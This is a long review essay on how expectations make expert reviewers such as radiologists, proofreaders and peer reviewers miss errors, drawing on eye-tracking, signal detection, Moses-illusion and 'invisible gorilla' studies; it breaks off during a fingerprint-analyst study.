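# How expectations make expert reviewers miss errors, and whether AI drafts make it worse

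## Expectation and error detection: the basic ideas

Radiologists, proofreaders, peer reviewers and programmers all sometimes miss mistakes that they know how to recognise. Lee, Lau and Stuckey report one case in *An endless line on the chest radiograph*. Doctors put a catheter into the large vein in the right groin of a 40-year-old man who had taken a drug overdose. The notes recorded the procedure as successful and uncomplicated. A chest X-ray afterwards showed a metal line running over the two great veins that lead into the heart, with neither end in the picture. The line was the guidewire, which doctors use to slide a catheter into place and should then remove. Neither the radiologist nor the intensive-care doctor reacted to it. Staff removed the catheter, and the man went home two days later with the wire still inside him. It was found only at the post-mortem, after he died of an unrelated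 pneumonia two years later. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two doctors may have thought the line was an object outside the patient's body.

A radiologist can miss a retained guidewire that would be obvious if they were looking for one. This is an expectation-driven blind spot, in which a reviewer misses an error they know how to recognise because their expectations affect where they look, what they perceive or how they judge it. Such failures matter more now that many reviewers check AI drafts, which tend to read smoothly whether or not they are correct.

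Reviewers sometimes miss errors because they don't know enough, not because of what they expect. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe code reviews by paid OpenAI contractors with a median of five years' experience in the programming language Python. The contractors spent around fifty minutes on each piece of code and still missed many bugs. The researchers attribute this mainly to the short review time, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge (of particular code libraries, for instance), and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

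*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of brain specialists in which lack of knowledge explains much less of the error. Neuroradiologists missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients during routine readings of their MRI scans. Two other radiologists, told to look for that type of lesion, found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. Some of the gap may reflect individual skill, but the lesions were plainly visible.

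Fatigue is harder to separate out. It builds up over a session, whereas a blind spot can occur on the first case. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, a re-analysis of radiology experiments, found that readers spent 9 to 23 per cent less time per case by the end of a session.

Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) argue in *Normal blindness* that people miss visible things even when they do nothing wrong. Volunteers who search a display for a letter T among Ls, with as much time as they like, typically report no T on 5 to 10 per cent of the trials where one is in plain view. Wolfe and colleagues expect motivated observers to make fewer such errors, but do not say how many fewer.

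The term is also broader than inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a visible but unexpected thing while attending to another task. Hults and colleagues insist that the thing must be unexpected. A proofreader knows there may be typos, so a missed typo doesn't meet their definition, but it can still be an expectation-driven blind spot.

### Why experts rely on prediction

Reviewers have to rely on expectation because the eye takes in less than it seems to. According to Wolfe and colleagues, the eye rests on one spot for about 200 to 250 milliseconds before moving on. In one of their displays, about 17 letters are close enough to that spot for the viewer to identify, but the viewer can get through only 8 to 12 of them in that time, even at 40 to 50 letters a second, which is about the fastest rate any researcher would propose. Prior knowledge has to supply much of the rest. Psychologists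 call this top-down processing, meaning perception guided by what the observer already knows or expects rather than by what is on the page or screen. Wolfe and colleagues argue that people experience the most probable version of the scene, and that they need more evidence to recognise an improbable object than a probable one.

Looking only where a target is likely to be usually saves time. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, give the example of searching for a pepper grinder in one's own kitchen. Skipping the floor makes the search quicker, except on the rare day when the grinder is there and the search fails. Radiologists learn to narrow their search in the same way as they gain experience. In one study of lung CT scans that Wu and Wolfe cite, radiologists searched on average only 26 per cent of the lung tissue, but that portion contained 75 per cent of the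 nodules (small round spots that can be early cancers). The remaining quarter lay outside the area searched, so this shortcut can miss disease in patients who have it in an unusual place.

Expectations also come from outside the image. The doctors in the guidewire case had been told in a note that all had gone well. Joann Elmore and colleagues gave ten radiologists mammograms on two occasions, five months apart (University of Washington, 1996). The radiologists were less accurate when they knew the patient's history, both missing cancers and recommending further tests for women who had none. The effect was small but significant according to the university's announcement, while Elmore spoke of "much less accurate" readings, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

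Whether expertise protects against blind spots therefore depends on what it teaches people to expect. Hults and colleagues cite a simulated traffic stop in which a gun lay in view on the dashboard. About 58 per cent of police trainees failed to notice it, compared with a third of experienced officers. Experience may have helped because officers have good reason to think of guns. But Wolfe and colleagues report that driving skill does not seem to protect drivers from looking towards a motorcycle and failing to see it.

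### Three points at which a review can fail

In the 1970s the radiology researchers Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded clinicians' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. They sorted the misses into three groups. In a search error, the eye never lands on the nodule. In a recognition error, it lands there briefly and moves on, with no sign that the reader noticed anything. In a decision error, the reader looks long enough to have picked the nodule out, but dismisses it. Search errors made up about 30 per cent of the misses, recognition errors 25 per cent and decision errors 45 per cent, so the reader had looked at the nodule in about 70 per cent of the misses.

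Expectation can act at each point. It can direct the eyes elsewhere, cut short the processing of an unlikely object, or suggest an innocent explanation for something the reader has noticed. If the doctors in the guidewire case took the wire for an object outside the body, they made a decision error. But nobody tracked their eyes, and asking them where they had looked would have revealed little. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which volunteers viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on twelve places they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else might have looked.

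An eye tracker records where the eyes went, but researchers have to infer what the person perceived. To call a miss a search error, they must first decide how near to the target the gaze has to come, and estimates of that distance differ even for nodules on chest X-rays. One experiment put the useful radius at 3.5 degrees of visual angle; in another, detection had fallen by half at 5 degrees. Conclusions about how common search errors are differ accordingly. In a CT study that Diagnostic Imaging reported, between 14 and 71 of the 157 nodules, depending on the radiologist, never came within the zone around the gaze. Yet *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on lung cancer detection, concludes that misses with no gaze on the target were rare.

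The line between recognition and decision errors is even less reliable, because it depends on how long the reader looks at the abnormality. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, explain that Kundel and Nodine counted a look of under 600 milliseconds as a recognition error and a longer one as a decision error. Another group set the cut-off at 1,000 milliseconds, so an 800-millisecond look would be a decision error for Kundel and Nodine but a recognition error for the other group. Adamo and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, add that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so any single cut-off will misclassify some errors. A long look may also mean that the reader is puzzled and hasn't recognised the abnormality at all. Brunyé and colleagues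 recommend combining eye tracking with other evidence, such as readers saying aloud what they see.

The proportions also change with the task. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation*, decision errors are the most common kind on chest X-rays but were a fairly small share in one study of chest CT. In virtual fly-throughs of the colon, there were almost no search errors, and most misses were recognition errors. The 30–25–45 split describes one kind of image, and there is no reason to assume it holds for prose or code.

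The scheme may need to include memory too. In *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) point to drivers in a simulator who looked straight at an oncoming motorcycle and then failed to report it. These misses were correlated with the number of head movements the drivers made after looking at the motorcycle, which suggests that some of them saw it and forgot it.

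### Ability and willingness to report

Researchers compare reviewers by counting what they flag. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that a reviewer reports. Medical researchers use sensitivity, the share of true problems flagged, and specificity, the share of sound cases correctly left alone. A flag on a sound item is a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 100 per cent minus the specificity. Detection rate and sensitivity are the same when each item is scored separately. They can differ in radiology, where a study may score whole patients. A reader who recalls a woman because of a harmless spot then gets credit if she has cancer elsewhere in the breast.

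A low detection rate has two possible causes. The reviewer may be less able to tell errors from sound work, or may tell them apart as well as ever and be less willing to speak up. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every item arouses some degree of suspicion, higher on average for errors than for sound items but with overlap, and that the reviewer flags whatever passes a personal cut-off. If suspicion follows a bell curve of equal width for both kinds of item, then

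ability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of zero means guessing. The higher c is, the more it takes to make the reviewer flag something.

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 items, of which 20 contain planted errors and 80 are sound. On a normal day she flags 12 of the items with errors and 8 of the sound ones. Her hit rate (H) is 0.60 and her false-alarm rate (F) is 0.10. The corresponding z values are 0.25 and −1.28, so d′ is 1.53. The table compares that day with two worse ones.

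| | Errors flagged (of 20) | Sound items flagged (of 80) | Detection rate | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 12 | 8 | 60% | 90% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Less willing | 8 | 3 | 40% | 96% | 1.53 | 1.02 |
| Less able | 8 | 18 | 40% | 78% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

She catches 8 errors on each of the two bad days, and the days differ only in the number of false alarms. With numbers this small, chance alone could produce much of that difference, so experiments need many items or many reviewers.

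The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Nartker and colleagues note that instructions or different rewards can move a cut-off, whereas a failure of perception calls for changing the search or what people are searching for. In their own experiments, they found both problems at once. Volunteers who said they had seen nothing unusual still did better than chance when asked whether the object had been on the left or the right.

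Real data often don't fit the table neatly. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* compared radiologists' results on a training set, where they received immediate feedback, with their results on a second set afterwards. Sensitivity was 11.4 per cent higher on the second set and specificity 18.5 per cent lower, which looks like a greater willingness to report abnormalities. But the share of actual lesions found also rose, by 18.7 per cent. Of two summary measures of accuracy, the one that scores whole cases fell, while the one that gives credit for marking the right spot rose. The two sets also contained different cases, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

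### Why researchers plant errors

All these measures require knowing how many errors there were, which nobody knows in ordinary work because the known errors are only the ones somebody caught. McAleese and colleagues faced this problem with code written by ChatGPT. One of their collections contained natural bugs that earlier reviewers had spotted, and these were easy to find again. For the other, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and record what each one was. Planting errors gives researchers a full count and a clear standard for scoring. But the inserted bugs were harder to catch and more severe on average, and their pattern differed from that of ChatGPT's own mistakes. The detection rate for planted errors is therefore a poor guide to the share of natural errors that reviewers catch.

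The best-known trials come from peer review. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in it. On average the reviewers reported 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care who had unknowingly reviewed a doctored paper for the same journal, later objected in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that such counts mislead. She had named three fatal flaws, offered to supply more, and stopped. She is right that reviewers may notice errors they don't report, but this can't explain all the missing errors. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop early, yet in Schroter and colleagues' trial they reported fewer errors than those who did recommend it.

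Planting errors changes the setting as well as the material. Natural errors can be so rare that a study has to include them at a higher rate than reviewers meet in real work. For *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, researchers wanted radiologists to judge whether tubes were correctly placed on chest X-rays. Only 0.8 per cent of the images showed a misplaced breathing tube and 3.0 per cent a misplaced feeding tube, so the researchers put every such case into a smaller set. Readers who meet more errors than usual may come to expect them, which would change the expectations being studied. People also don't necessarily perform better in an experiment. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur and colleagues, 2008) found that nine experienced radiologists did significantly better, and differed less from one another, in the clinic than when they read the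 same mammograms in a study.

Ignorance, haste and expectation all make reviewers miss more errors, so even a perfect count of missed errors is not enough to determine their cause. To isolate the effect of expectation, an experimenter has to keep the error the same and change only what the reviewer has been led to expect.

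## How readers miss errors in text

Experiments on reading support much of the popular explanation for missed typos, which is that people look at some words, guess the others from context, and see what ought to be on the page. But readers also miss many errors that they have looked straight at. The evidence is weak for the idea that writers are the worst checkers of their own work because they already know what they meant to say.

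### Which words readers skip

A reader's eyes move along the line in jumps, pausing on some words and skipping others. Researchers call each pause a fixation. Readers skip short words most, because they can often identify one at the edge of their vision while still looking at the word before it. They also skip a word more often when it is common or when the sentence so far makes it easy to guess.

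Researchers measure how predictable a word is by giving people the beginning of a sentence and asking for the next word. The share of people who give a particular word is its cloze probability. Most people would continue "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly a" with "kite", so "kite" has a cloze probability close to 1. *Prediction in reading* (Wong, Reichle and Veldre, 2024) reviews about forty years of work on predictable words. In the earliest eye-movement study it describes, Ehrlich and Rayner ran two experiments, one with the same word in two contexts and the other with two words in the same context. In both, readers skipped the predictable word more often and spent less time on it when they did look at it.

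These differences can be small. Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014), in *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, tracked the eyes of 48 people aged 18 to 25 as they read single sentences for meaning. The readers skipped 17 per cent of common five-letter words and 12 per cent of rare ones. They skipped 20 per cent of predictable words and 17 per cent of unpredictable ones, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. But Wong and colleagues find the same pattern across many studies. At these rates, readers look at most words of this length, even ones they could have guessed.

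Researchers disagree about how context helps. Readers may predict a word before they reach it, or they may simply find it easier to process once they see it. In a well-known experiment, DeLong and colleagues found evidence for prediction, but later studies failed to reproduce it. They recorded brain activity while people read sentences like the one about the kite, some of which ended with "an airplane" instead. The response to "a" or "an" already varied with how predictable the noun was, as if readers had a particular noun in mind before they saw it. Wong and colleagues also point out that most words in ordinary text are only weakly or moderately predictable, so a reader who predicted one specific word each time would usually be wrong. Readers may make looser predictions instead, such as that a verb is coming.

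A proofreader could miss an error because a word that fits its context gets less scrutiny. Three experiments provide direct evidence of this. People read a passage containing misspelled words, some easy to predict from the sentence and others hard. In all three experiments, readers caught the errors more reliably in the words that were hard to predict, a result that comes close to isolating the effect of expectation.

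Readers are also more likely to miss misspellings of familiar words. Schotter and colleagues cite earlier research in which readers were more likely to notice "sleat" (for "sleet") than "grean" (for "green"). "Green" is the more common word, and readers seem more likely to read a misspelling as the correct word when they see that word often.

### Misspellings, wrong words and small words

A spelling error can produce a string that isn't a word, like "trcak" for "track", or a real word that is wrong in its context, like "trial" for "trail" in a sentence about running. Schotter and colleagues divide reading into five processes to explain why the second kind should be harder to catch. The reader checks whether the letters form a word, identifies exactly which letters they are, retrieves the word's meaning and grammar, combines it with the rest of the sentence, and checks that it fits. The reader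 can catch "trcak" at the first process, but because "trial" is a real word, the reader can catch it only by noticing that its meaning doesn't fit the sentence.

The researchers tested this by asking people to read sentences for meaning and then proofread others. They told one group of 48 to expect misspellings and another group of 48 to expect wrong words. A third of the proofreading sentences contained an error, always made by swapping two letters. After every wrong answer, the word "INCORRECT!" stayed on the screen for three seconds.

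| | Misspellings | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 89% | 81% |
| Sound sentences flagged | 2% | 3–4% |
| Ability to tell errors from sound text (d′) | 3.05 | 2.53 |
| Words per minute, reading for meaning | 327 | 304 |
| Words per minute, proofreading | 299 | 226 |
| Errors looked at on the first pass | 89% | 89% |
| Time on the error, first pass | 375 ms | 330 ms |
| Time on the error, including rereading | 513 ms | 710 ms |
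| Errors the reader went back to | 28% | 46% |

The readers looking for wrong words slowed down much more than those looking for misspellings, but still missed nearly twice as many errors. They were less able to tell errors from correct text. They were about as willing to report an error, with a cut-off (c), calculated from the group averages, of about 0.47 for wrong words and 0.41 for misspellings.

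Skipping doesn't explain the difference either, because both groups looked at 89 per cent of the errors on the first pass. Readers paused longer over a misspelling as soon as they reached it, but they often had to return to a wrong word before they could judge it. Schotter and colleagues suggest that readers waited to see whether the rest of the sentence would make sense of the word. For example, "The marathon runners trained on the trial" would make sense if the next word were "course".

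How eye movements changed also depended on the type of error. The first group looked at a rare word 14 milliseconds longer than a common one during ordinary reading, and 45 milliseconds longer during proofreading. The effect of predictability barely changed. This makes sense if readers were mainly checking whether each string was a word, because that check is harder for rare words and context helps little with it. The second group paid more attention to context when proofreading. Including rereading, they spent 21 milliseconds longer on an unpredictable word than on a predictable one when reading for meaning, and 75 milliseconds longer when proofreading.

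Proofreaders therefore adjust their reading to the errors they expect, rather than just reading more carefully. This suggests that someone checking for misspellings would be poorly prepared for a wrong word, but Schotter and colleagues didn't test readers on kinds of error they weren't looking for. Each sentence also had at most one error, so the experiment can't show whether finding one error makes readers miss the next.

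Proofreaders find a smaller share of errors in longer passages that mix error types. Hargis, Yue and colleagues (2016), in *Metacognition and proofreading*, gave 31 students and 31 older adults two passages each, of about 240 words and sixteen errors per passage. Readers found only 53 per cent of the errors, even though they had three minutes per passage, enough to read at about 80 words a minute, far slower than Schotter's proofreaders. Schotter's task was easier because participants read one sentence at a time, looked for one known type of error and received constant feedback.

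The rule that wrong words are harder to catch than misspellings did not hold for every type of error. Averaged over both age groups, readers found about 71 per cent of misspellings in words of one or two syllables and 59 per cent of homophones (words that sound the same as the right one), but only 48 per cent of misspellings in words of three or four syllables and 38 per cent of errors in verb tense or agreement. Some readers may have missed the misspellings in long words because they didn't know how to spell them, not because they saw what they expected to see.

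Readers are also more likely to miss a wrong word if it sounds like the right one. In research that Schotter and colleagues cite, readers were less likely to notice when "male" was replaced with "mail" than with "mile". A homophone sounds correct to someone who hears the sentence in their head.

Readers also easily miss errors in function words, such as "of", "the" and "or". Burgoyne (2019), in *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise*, planted errors in student essays and found that proofreaders caught fewer of them in function words than in content words, which carry most of the meaning. Function words tend to be short, common and predictable from the grammar, the three features that lead readers to skip words. Readers can also usually understand a sentence with "or" where "of" should be.

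### Whether one's own writing is hardest to proofread

The first experiments found that people proofread better when they know a text well, even though they should do worse if expectation hides errors. In *Proofreading familiar text*, Levy (1983) had people read correct versions of short passages several times and then look for typos, such as "ahout" for "about", in faulty versions. They caught roughly 10 per cent more typos than people who hadn't seen the passages before, and they worked faster.

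In a second paper called *Proofreading familiar text*, Levy and Begin (1984) removed a possible flaw in the original design and again found that people proofread familiar text faster and more accurately. They concluded that familiarity made readers more efficient at analysing both the letters and the meaning, rather than leading them to stop reading and just scan for odd strings of letters. In 1986 Levy and three co-authors found that familiarity also helped readers catch real words that were wrong in context, such as "sale" for "sail" and "major" for "mayor", which such scanning would have missed. Readers who already know what a passage says can spend less effort on understanding it, and they can compare the faulty version with what they remember.

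An author knows a text differently from someone who has read it three times. In a study described by Burgoyne, Daneman and Stainton (1993) asked students to spend half an hour writing an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later, some students proofread their own essay, others proofread another student's essay for the first time, and the rest proofread another student's essay after reading a correct version three times. The researchers had added errors to all the essays, such as "student like" for "student life", and told the students they had done so.

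Students caught about 20 per cent fewer errors in their own essay than in someone else's essay that they had already read. Much of the advice to have another person check one's work rests on this figure, but it exaggerates the benefit, because that person has usually not read the text before. Students reading an essay for the first time caught about 7 per cent fewer errors than those who had already read it. Students checking their own essay therefore caught about 13 or 14 per cent fewer errors than new readers did.

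Daneman and Stainton argued that the writers were too familiar with their own essays. A writer might look at an occasional word and use it to recall the rest of the sentence. In a second experiment, the students waited two weeks before proofreading. They did as well on their own essays as on familiar essays by other people, which suggests that the problem was how freshly they remembered the text, not that they had written it.

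These experiments had only about ten people in each condition. With two groups of ten, a standard comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. Small experiments can also exaggerate the effects they find, so the result needed repeating.

Later results are mixed. In one set of experiments, people read a passage and then either typed it out or wrote an essay based on it. Both groups proofread the passage faster afterwards, but only those who had typed it out became more accurate. This fits the idea that composing text creates a less helpful kind of familiarity. But in another experiment, proofreaders dealt better with errors in their own writing than in other people's. A computer program had replaced function words in both with other real words, and proofreaders apparently noticed words they had not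 written.

Burgoyne ran two larger tests with eye tracking. In the first, students wrote essays and then proofread essays with added errors. Those who proofread their own did no worse than those who proofread someone else's. Burgoyne considered whether they had been familiar with their essays but not overfamiliar, so in the second experiment he had students study the text before proofreading it and gave them a memory test. This time, students who proofread their own writing did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

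The overfamiliarity theory is hard to refute in this form because it doesn't specify the point at which familiarity stops helping and starts hurting. Whether authors do well or badly, one can explain the result by calling them familiar or overfamiliar with the text. A proper test would require measuring familiarity separately and predicting when performance should drop.

The experiments also did not test whether authors catch mistakes they made themselves, because the researchers or their software inserted the errors into the authors' text. A writer who believes that a wrong spelling is right will not catch it even after two weeks, though a colleague might. That is a good reason to ask someone else to check a text, but the writer misses the error from lack of knowledge, not because of expectation. The belief that authors cannot see errors in their own work that they would spot in anyone else's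 has little support beyond one small experiment.

Other differences between readers were more clearly related to how well they proofread. In the second session of Burgoyne's first experiment, proofreading performance correlated at 0.45 with scores on Letter Sets, a reasoning test in which people find the group of letters that breaks the rule the others follow. Hargis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between how motivated the older adults said they were and how many errors they found, compared with only about 0.3 among the students. Interest in the passage was almost unrelated to the number of errors found in either group.

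Readers in Hargis and colleagues' study overestimated how many errors they found. Before starting, they expected to find 65 per cent on average. Afterwards, they thought they had found 66 per cent, but they had found 53. They were just as overconfident about the second passage. Readers can also misjudge which methods work. Reading aloud improves proofreading and a hard-to-read font does not, according to research summarised in The Learning Scientists' *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022), but people who had just done better reading aloud rated silent reading equally highly.

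### Errors of meaning, and whether experts catch them

Readers can overlook a false statement even when they know the facts. In the best-known demonstration, Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People usually answer "two", although they know that Noah had the ark. In the original experiments, people who knew this still missed the error about half the time.

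The Moses illusion is a clear case of readers missing an error because of their expectations. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two". Researchers check afterwards that these people know it was Noah, which rules out ignorance. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* describes the effect as very robust. It also occurs with other questions. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* reports that people usually accept a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon, despite knowing that he was a jazz musician.

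Readers miss the wrong name only when that person is similar to the right one. The illusion disappears when the question is about Nixon. *The Moses illusion* describes what was then the best-supported explanation, in which readers check a statement in two stages. They first roughly compare it with what they know, and they inspect it closely only if something seems not to match. Moses passes the rough comparison because he and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water. Nixon doesn't pass, so readers inspect the question closely and notice the error.

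On this account, reviewers are most likely to miss errors that are close to the truth. A reviewer who knows the subject well would catch a wildly wrong name or figure, but might accept one similar to the correct one without checking it against what they know.

The Moses illusion occurs even when people are looking for errors. When nobody has mentioned errors, people may notice Moses and politely answer the question they think was intended, but that doesn't explain why they miss errors they have been told to watch for. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) asked graduate students in biology and history to watch for errors while answering questions from both fields. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil. (They were looking for gold, in California.) Each student was an expert in only one of the subjects, so the researchers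 could compare the same people with and without expertise.

Students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat the false information later. But they still missed some, even when the researchers put the errors in bold type and underlined them. The students are unlikely to have skipped words that stood out this much. Cantor and Marsh conclude that people, including experts, often use a shortcut to judge whether a statement is true, without retrieving the relevant fact from memory. In the terms used for radiologists' errors, these misses look more like failures of recognition or decision than of search.

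Expectations also affect whether people notice errors. In *Memory and the Moses illusion*, Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) varied how many of their questions contained errors. People missed many of them, but caught more when errors were more common. With the same knowledge, a person can therefore check better or worse depending on how often the material has been wrong so far.

None of the studies of spelling errors tested professional proofreaders or editors. The closest participants were graduate students, who know their subject but don't check text for a living. A lifetime of reading doesn't seem to be enough on its own to make people better at finding errors. The older adults in Hargis and colleagues' study had an average age of 78 and slightly more education than the students, but found no more errors. Schotter and colleagues cite evidence that how common a word is has less effect on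 reading time for skilled readers than for average ones, but none of these studies tested whether that helps skilled readers catch errors.

Professional proofreaders may well do better than students, since they have practised looking for particular kinds of error and know which ones they tend to miss. The trial in which *BMJ* peer reviewers reported about three of nine major errors tested people doing their usual work, but the errors were mainly flaws in research, and the researchers did not vary what the reviewers expected to find.

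## How radiologists miss what they are not looking for

Radiologists who search a scan for one kind of abnormality often miss large, obvious things of another kind. The psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris made this sort of failure famous in 1999 with a video of two teams passing basketballs. Viewers counted one team's passes. A woman in a gorilla suit walked among the players for five seconds, and about half the viewers failed to notice her. They were busy with their assigned task rather than careless. Because the gorilla was visible but unexpected, this counts as inattentional blindness in the strict sense.

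Among viewers who followed the black team, 58 per cent noticed the black gorilla, compared with 27 per cent of those who followed the white team. The usual explanation is that a task gives people a template for what is relevant, such as a white shirt, and their attention filters out whatever doesn't match it. Hults and colleagues describe a more controlled test, in which people tracked black or white shapes on a computer screen. Those tracking black shapes noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one, while those tracking white shapes noticed the light grey one more often. Only the task differed between the groups, so it must have caused the difference.

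### A gorilla in a lung scan

In *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules. A CT scan is a stack of thin slices, and the radiologists could scroll freely through each stack for about three minutes. The scans averaged about ten nodules each. The last scan had 239 slices, and the researchers had added a picture of a gorilla to five of them, fainter on some than on others. The gorilla was 48 times the size of the average nodule.

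Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83 per cent) missed the gorilla. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it, so their error was in recognition rather than search.

The researchers gave the same task to 25 people with no medical training, and all 25 missed the gorilla. *Inattentional blindness in radiology* (Lavender and Greer, 2024) reports that these volunteers found only 12 per cent of the nodules, compared with 55 per cent for the radiologists. The radiologists were therefore far better at finding nodules and no worse at noticing the gorilla. They may have been slightly better at noticing it, but only four of them did, which is too few to tell. If training made no difference, all four people who noticed would still be radiologists about one time in twenty.

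Others have since put gorillas into X-rays. In the largest study, an online survey of 699 anaesthetists and trainees, only 34 (4.9 per cent) reported a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart. More people probably saw it, because the survey ended with only an invitation to comment on the case, whereas Drew and colleagues asked three increasingly specific questions.

### When the missed object is a cancer

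A radiologist who ignores a gorilla has arguably done nothing wrong, because it has no bearing on the diagnosis. Real scans, however, often contain incidental findings, which are abnormalities that may matter to the patient but are not the reason for the scan. Wu and Wolfe point out that hospitals typically expect radiologists to report these findings, and that radiologists train to find them and may have specific search strategies for them.

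Williams and colleagues (2021) therefore repeated the experiment with real disease. They asked 50 radiologists to mark the lung nodules in seven chest CT scans. The last scan also showed a breast cancer 9.1 centimetres across and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists (66 per cent) did not report the cancer, and 15 (30 per cent) did not report the lymph nodes. Neither years of experience nor the number of chest scans they read each week predicted who would notice these abnormalities.

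The radiologists missed these abnormalities less often than they missed the gorillas, perhaps because the abnormalities were medically meaningful. Hults and colleagues suggest that the cancer was harder to notice than the lymph nodes because the radiologists were searching inside the chest wall and the cancer lay outside it. If so, the template includes where to look as well as what to look for.

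In a second experiment, Williams and colleagues gave 30 other radiologists a list of six kinds of abnormality and asked them to tick all that were present. Only one missed the breast cancer. Radiologists can recognise a mass like this one, so most of the misses in the first experiment were caused by the radiologists' expectations rather than gaps in their knowledge.

It is less clear how much of the fall from 66 to 3 per cent came from widening the instruction. The second experiment used different radiologists, only two scans and no control group. The list also told the radiologists what they might find, which helps much more than a general request to report anything abnormal.

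Williams and colleagues found no such effect in another experiment. Radiologists viewed abdominal scans after being told that the patients were either liver donors or kidney donors. They searched the donated organ more thoroughly but didn't find significantly more abnormalities in it than in the other organ. They found 44 per cent of all the abnormalities. The researchers had asked for any region of concern, so both organs were part of the task. Together, the results suggest that a narrow instruction does most harm when it defines the whole task, as "mark the nodules" does, and less when it only indicates which part matters most.

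### Newer evidence and its critics

Lavender and Greer repeated the first experiment with the same scans and 32 radiologists recruited through cancer centres in Guangzhou, China. Twenty-five (78 per cent) did not report the breast cancer. Some of the radiologists completed a short checklist after each scan, but this made no difference. The radiologists found an average of seven of the eight nodules in the scan that contained the cancer, so they were plainly paying attention to their task.

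Lavender and Greer recruited 32 participants for their replication, though they had calculated that they needed 128, and 26 of the 32 were still in training. The higher miss rate doesn't show that trainees do worse than experienced radiologists, because the difference from the original 66 per cent could be due to chance. The participants also read about 180 scans a week, compared with 41 in the original study.

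Most participants, 86 per cent in one group and 94 per cent in the other, said the last scan had seemed different from the rest. Some may have half-noticed the cancer. But the last scan also came from a different source from the other six, which could have made it look different, and the question may have prompted people to say yes.

Hults and colleagues, who reviewed 14 papers on inattentional blindness in medicine, make the more basic argument that few of the studies clearly measured it. A radiologist knows that a chest scan may show a breast mass, and may reserve some attention for it. The mass would then not be truly unexpected, and missing it would be a failure to divide attention between two tasks. Showing two incidental findings at once creates a similar problem, because a radiologist who notices one may start looking for others. The gorilla avoids the first problem because nobody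 expects one, but for the same reason, missing it is weaker evidence about the errors that harm patients.

The label makes no difference to a patient, but it may matter for prevention, because people seem to differ in how well they divide attention but not in how readily they notice the unexpected. Hults and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 samples in which tests of memory, reasoning and attention barely predicted who would notice an unexpected object. If that holds for radiologists, hospitals could not solve the problem by hiring people who score well on such tests.

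Critics have also questioned whether people who miss the object are really blind to it. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, ran five online experiments with about 25,000 people. In one, a red line appeared for a fifth of a second while volunteers compared the arms of a cross. They were then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual and whether the line had been on the left or the right. Almost 29 per cent said they had noticed nothing unusual, and 63.6 per cent of them chose the correct side. That is the score we would expect if about a quarter of them knew the answer and the rest guessed.

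The researchers also included trials with no extra object, which earlier studies had not done, so they could separate people's ability to notice the object from their reluctance to report it. In one experiment, 71 per cent of people shown an extra object reported it, while 7 per cent of people shown none said they had noticed something. The resulting cut-off (c) of 0.45 means that people leaned towards saying no. Some may have doubted what they saw or worried that admitting it would suggest they hadn't been concentrating.

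Some radiologists in the gorilla and cancer experiments may likewise have seen more than they reported. But seeing a brief flash on a screen is very different from studying a scan for several minutes, and the result describes the group, so it can't show that any particular person was aware of the object. A faint impression of the cancer also does little to help the patient if the radiologist's report doesn't mention it.

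### A fault in experts, or the cost of concentrating

These results may mean that years of training to search for nodules have left radiologists unable to see anything else. Another interpretation is that focusing on nodules helps radiologists find more of them, but also causes radiologists to miss the gorilla.

*The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023) provides the clearest case of experts doing worse than novices. Robson and Tangen asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of prints came from the same source. The sixth and last pair contained a gorilla. Half of each group was shown a small one near the edge of a print. The other half was shown a silhouette that covered almost the whole print and looked like ridges thickened by extra pressure. Analysts learn to disregard that kind of variation because people press harder on some occasions than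 others.

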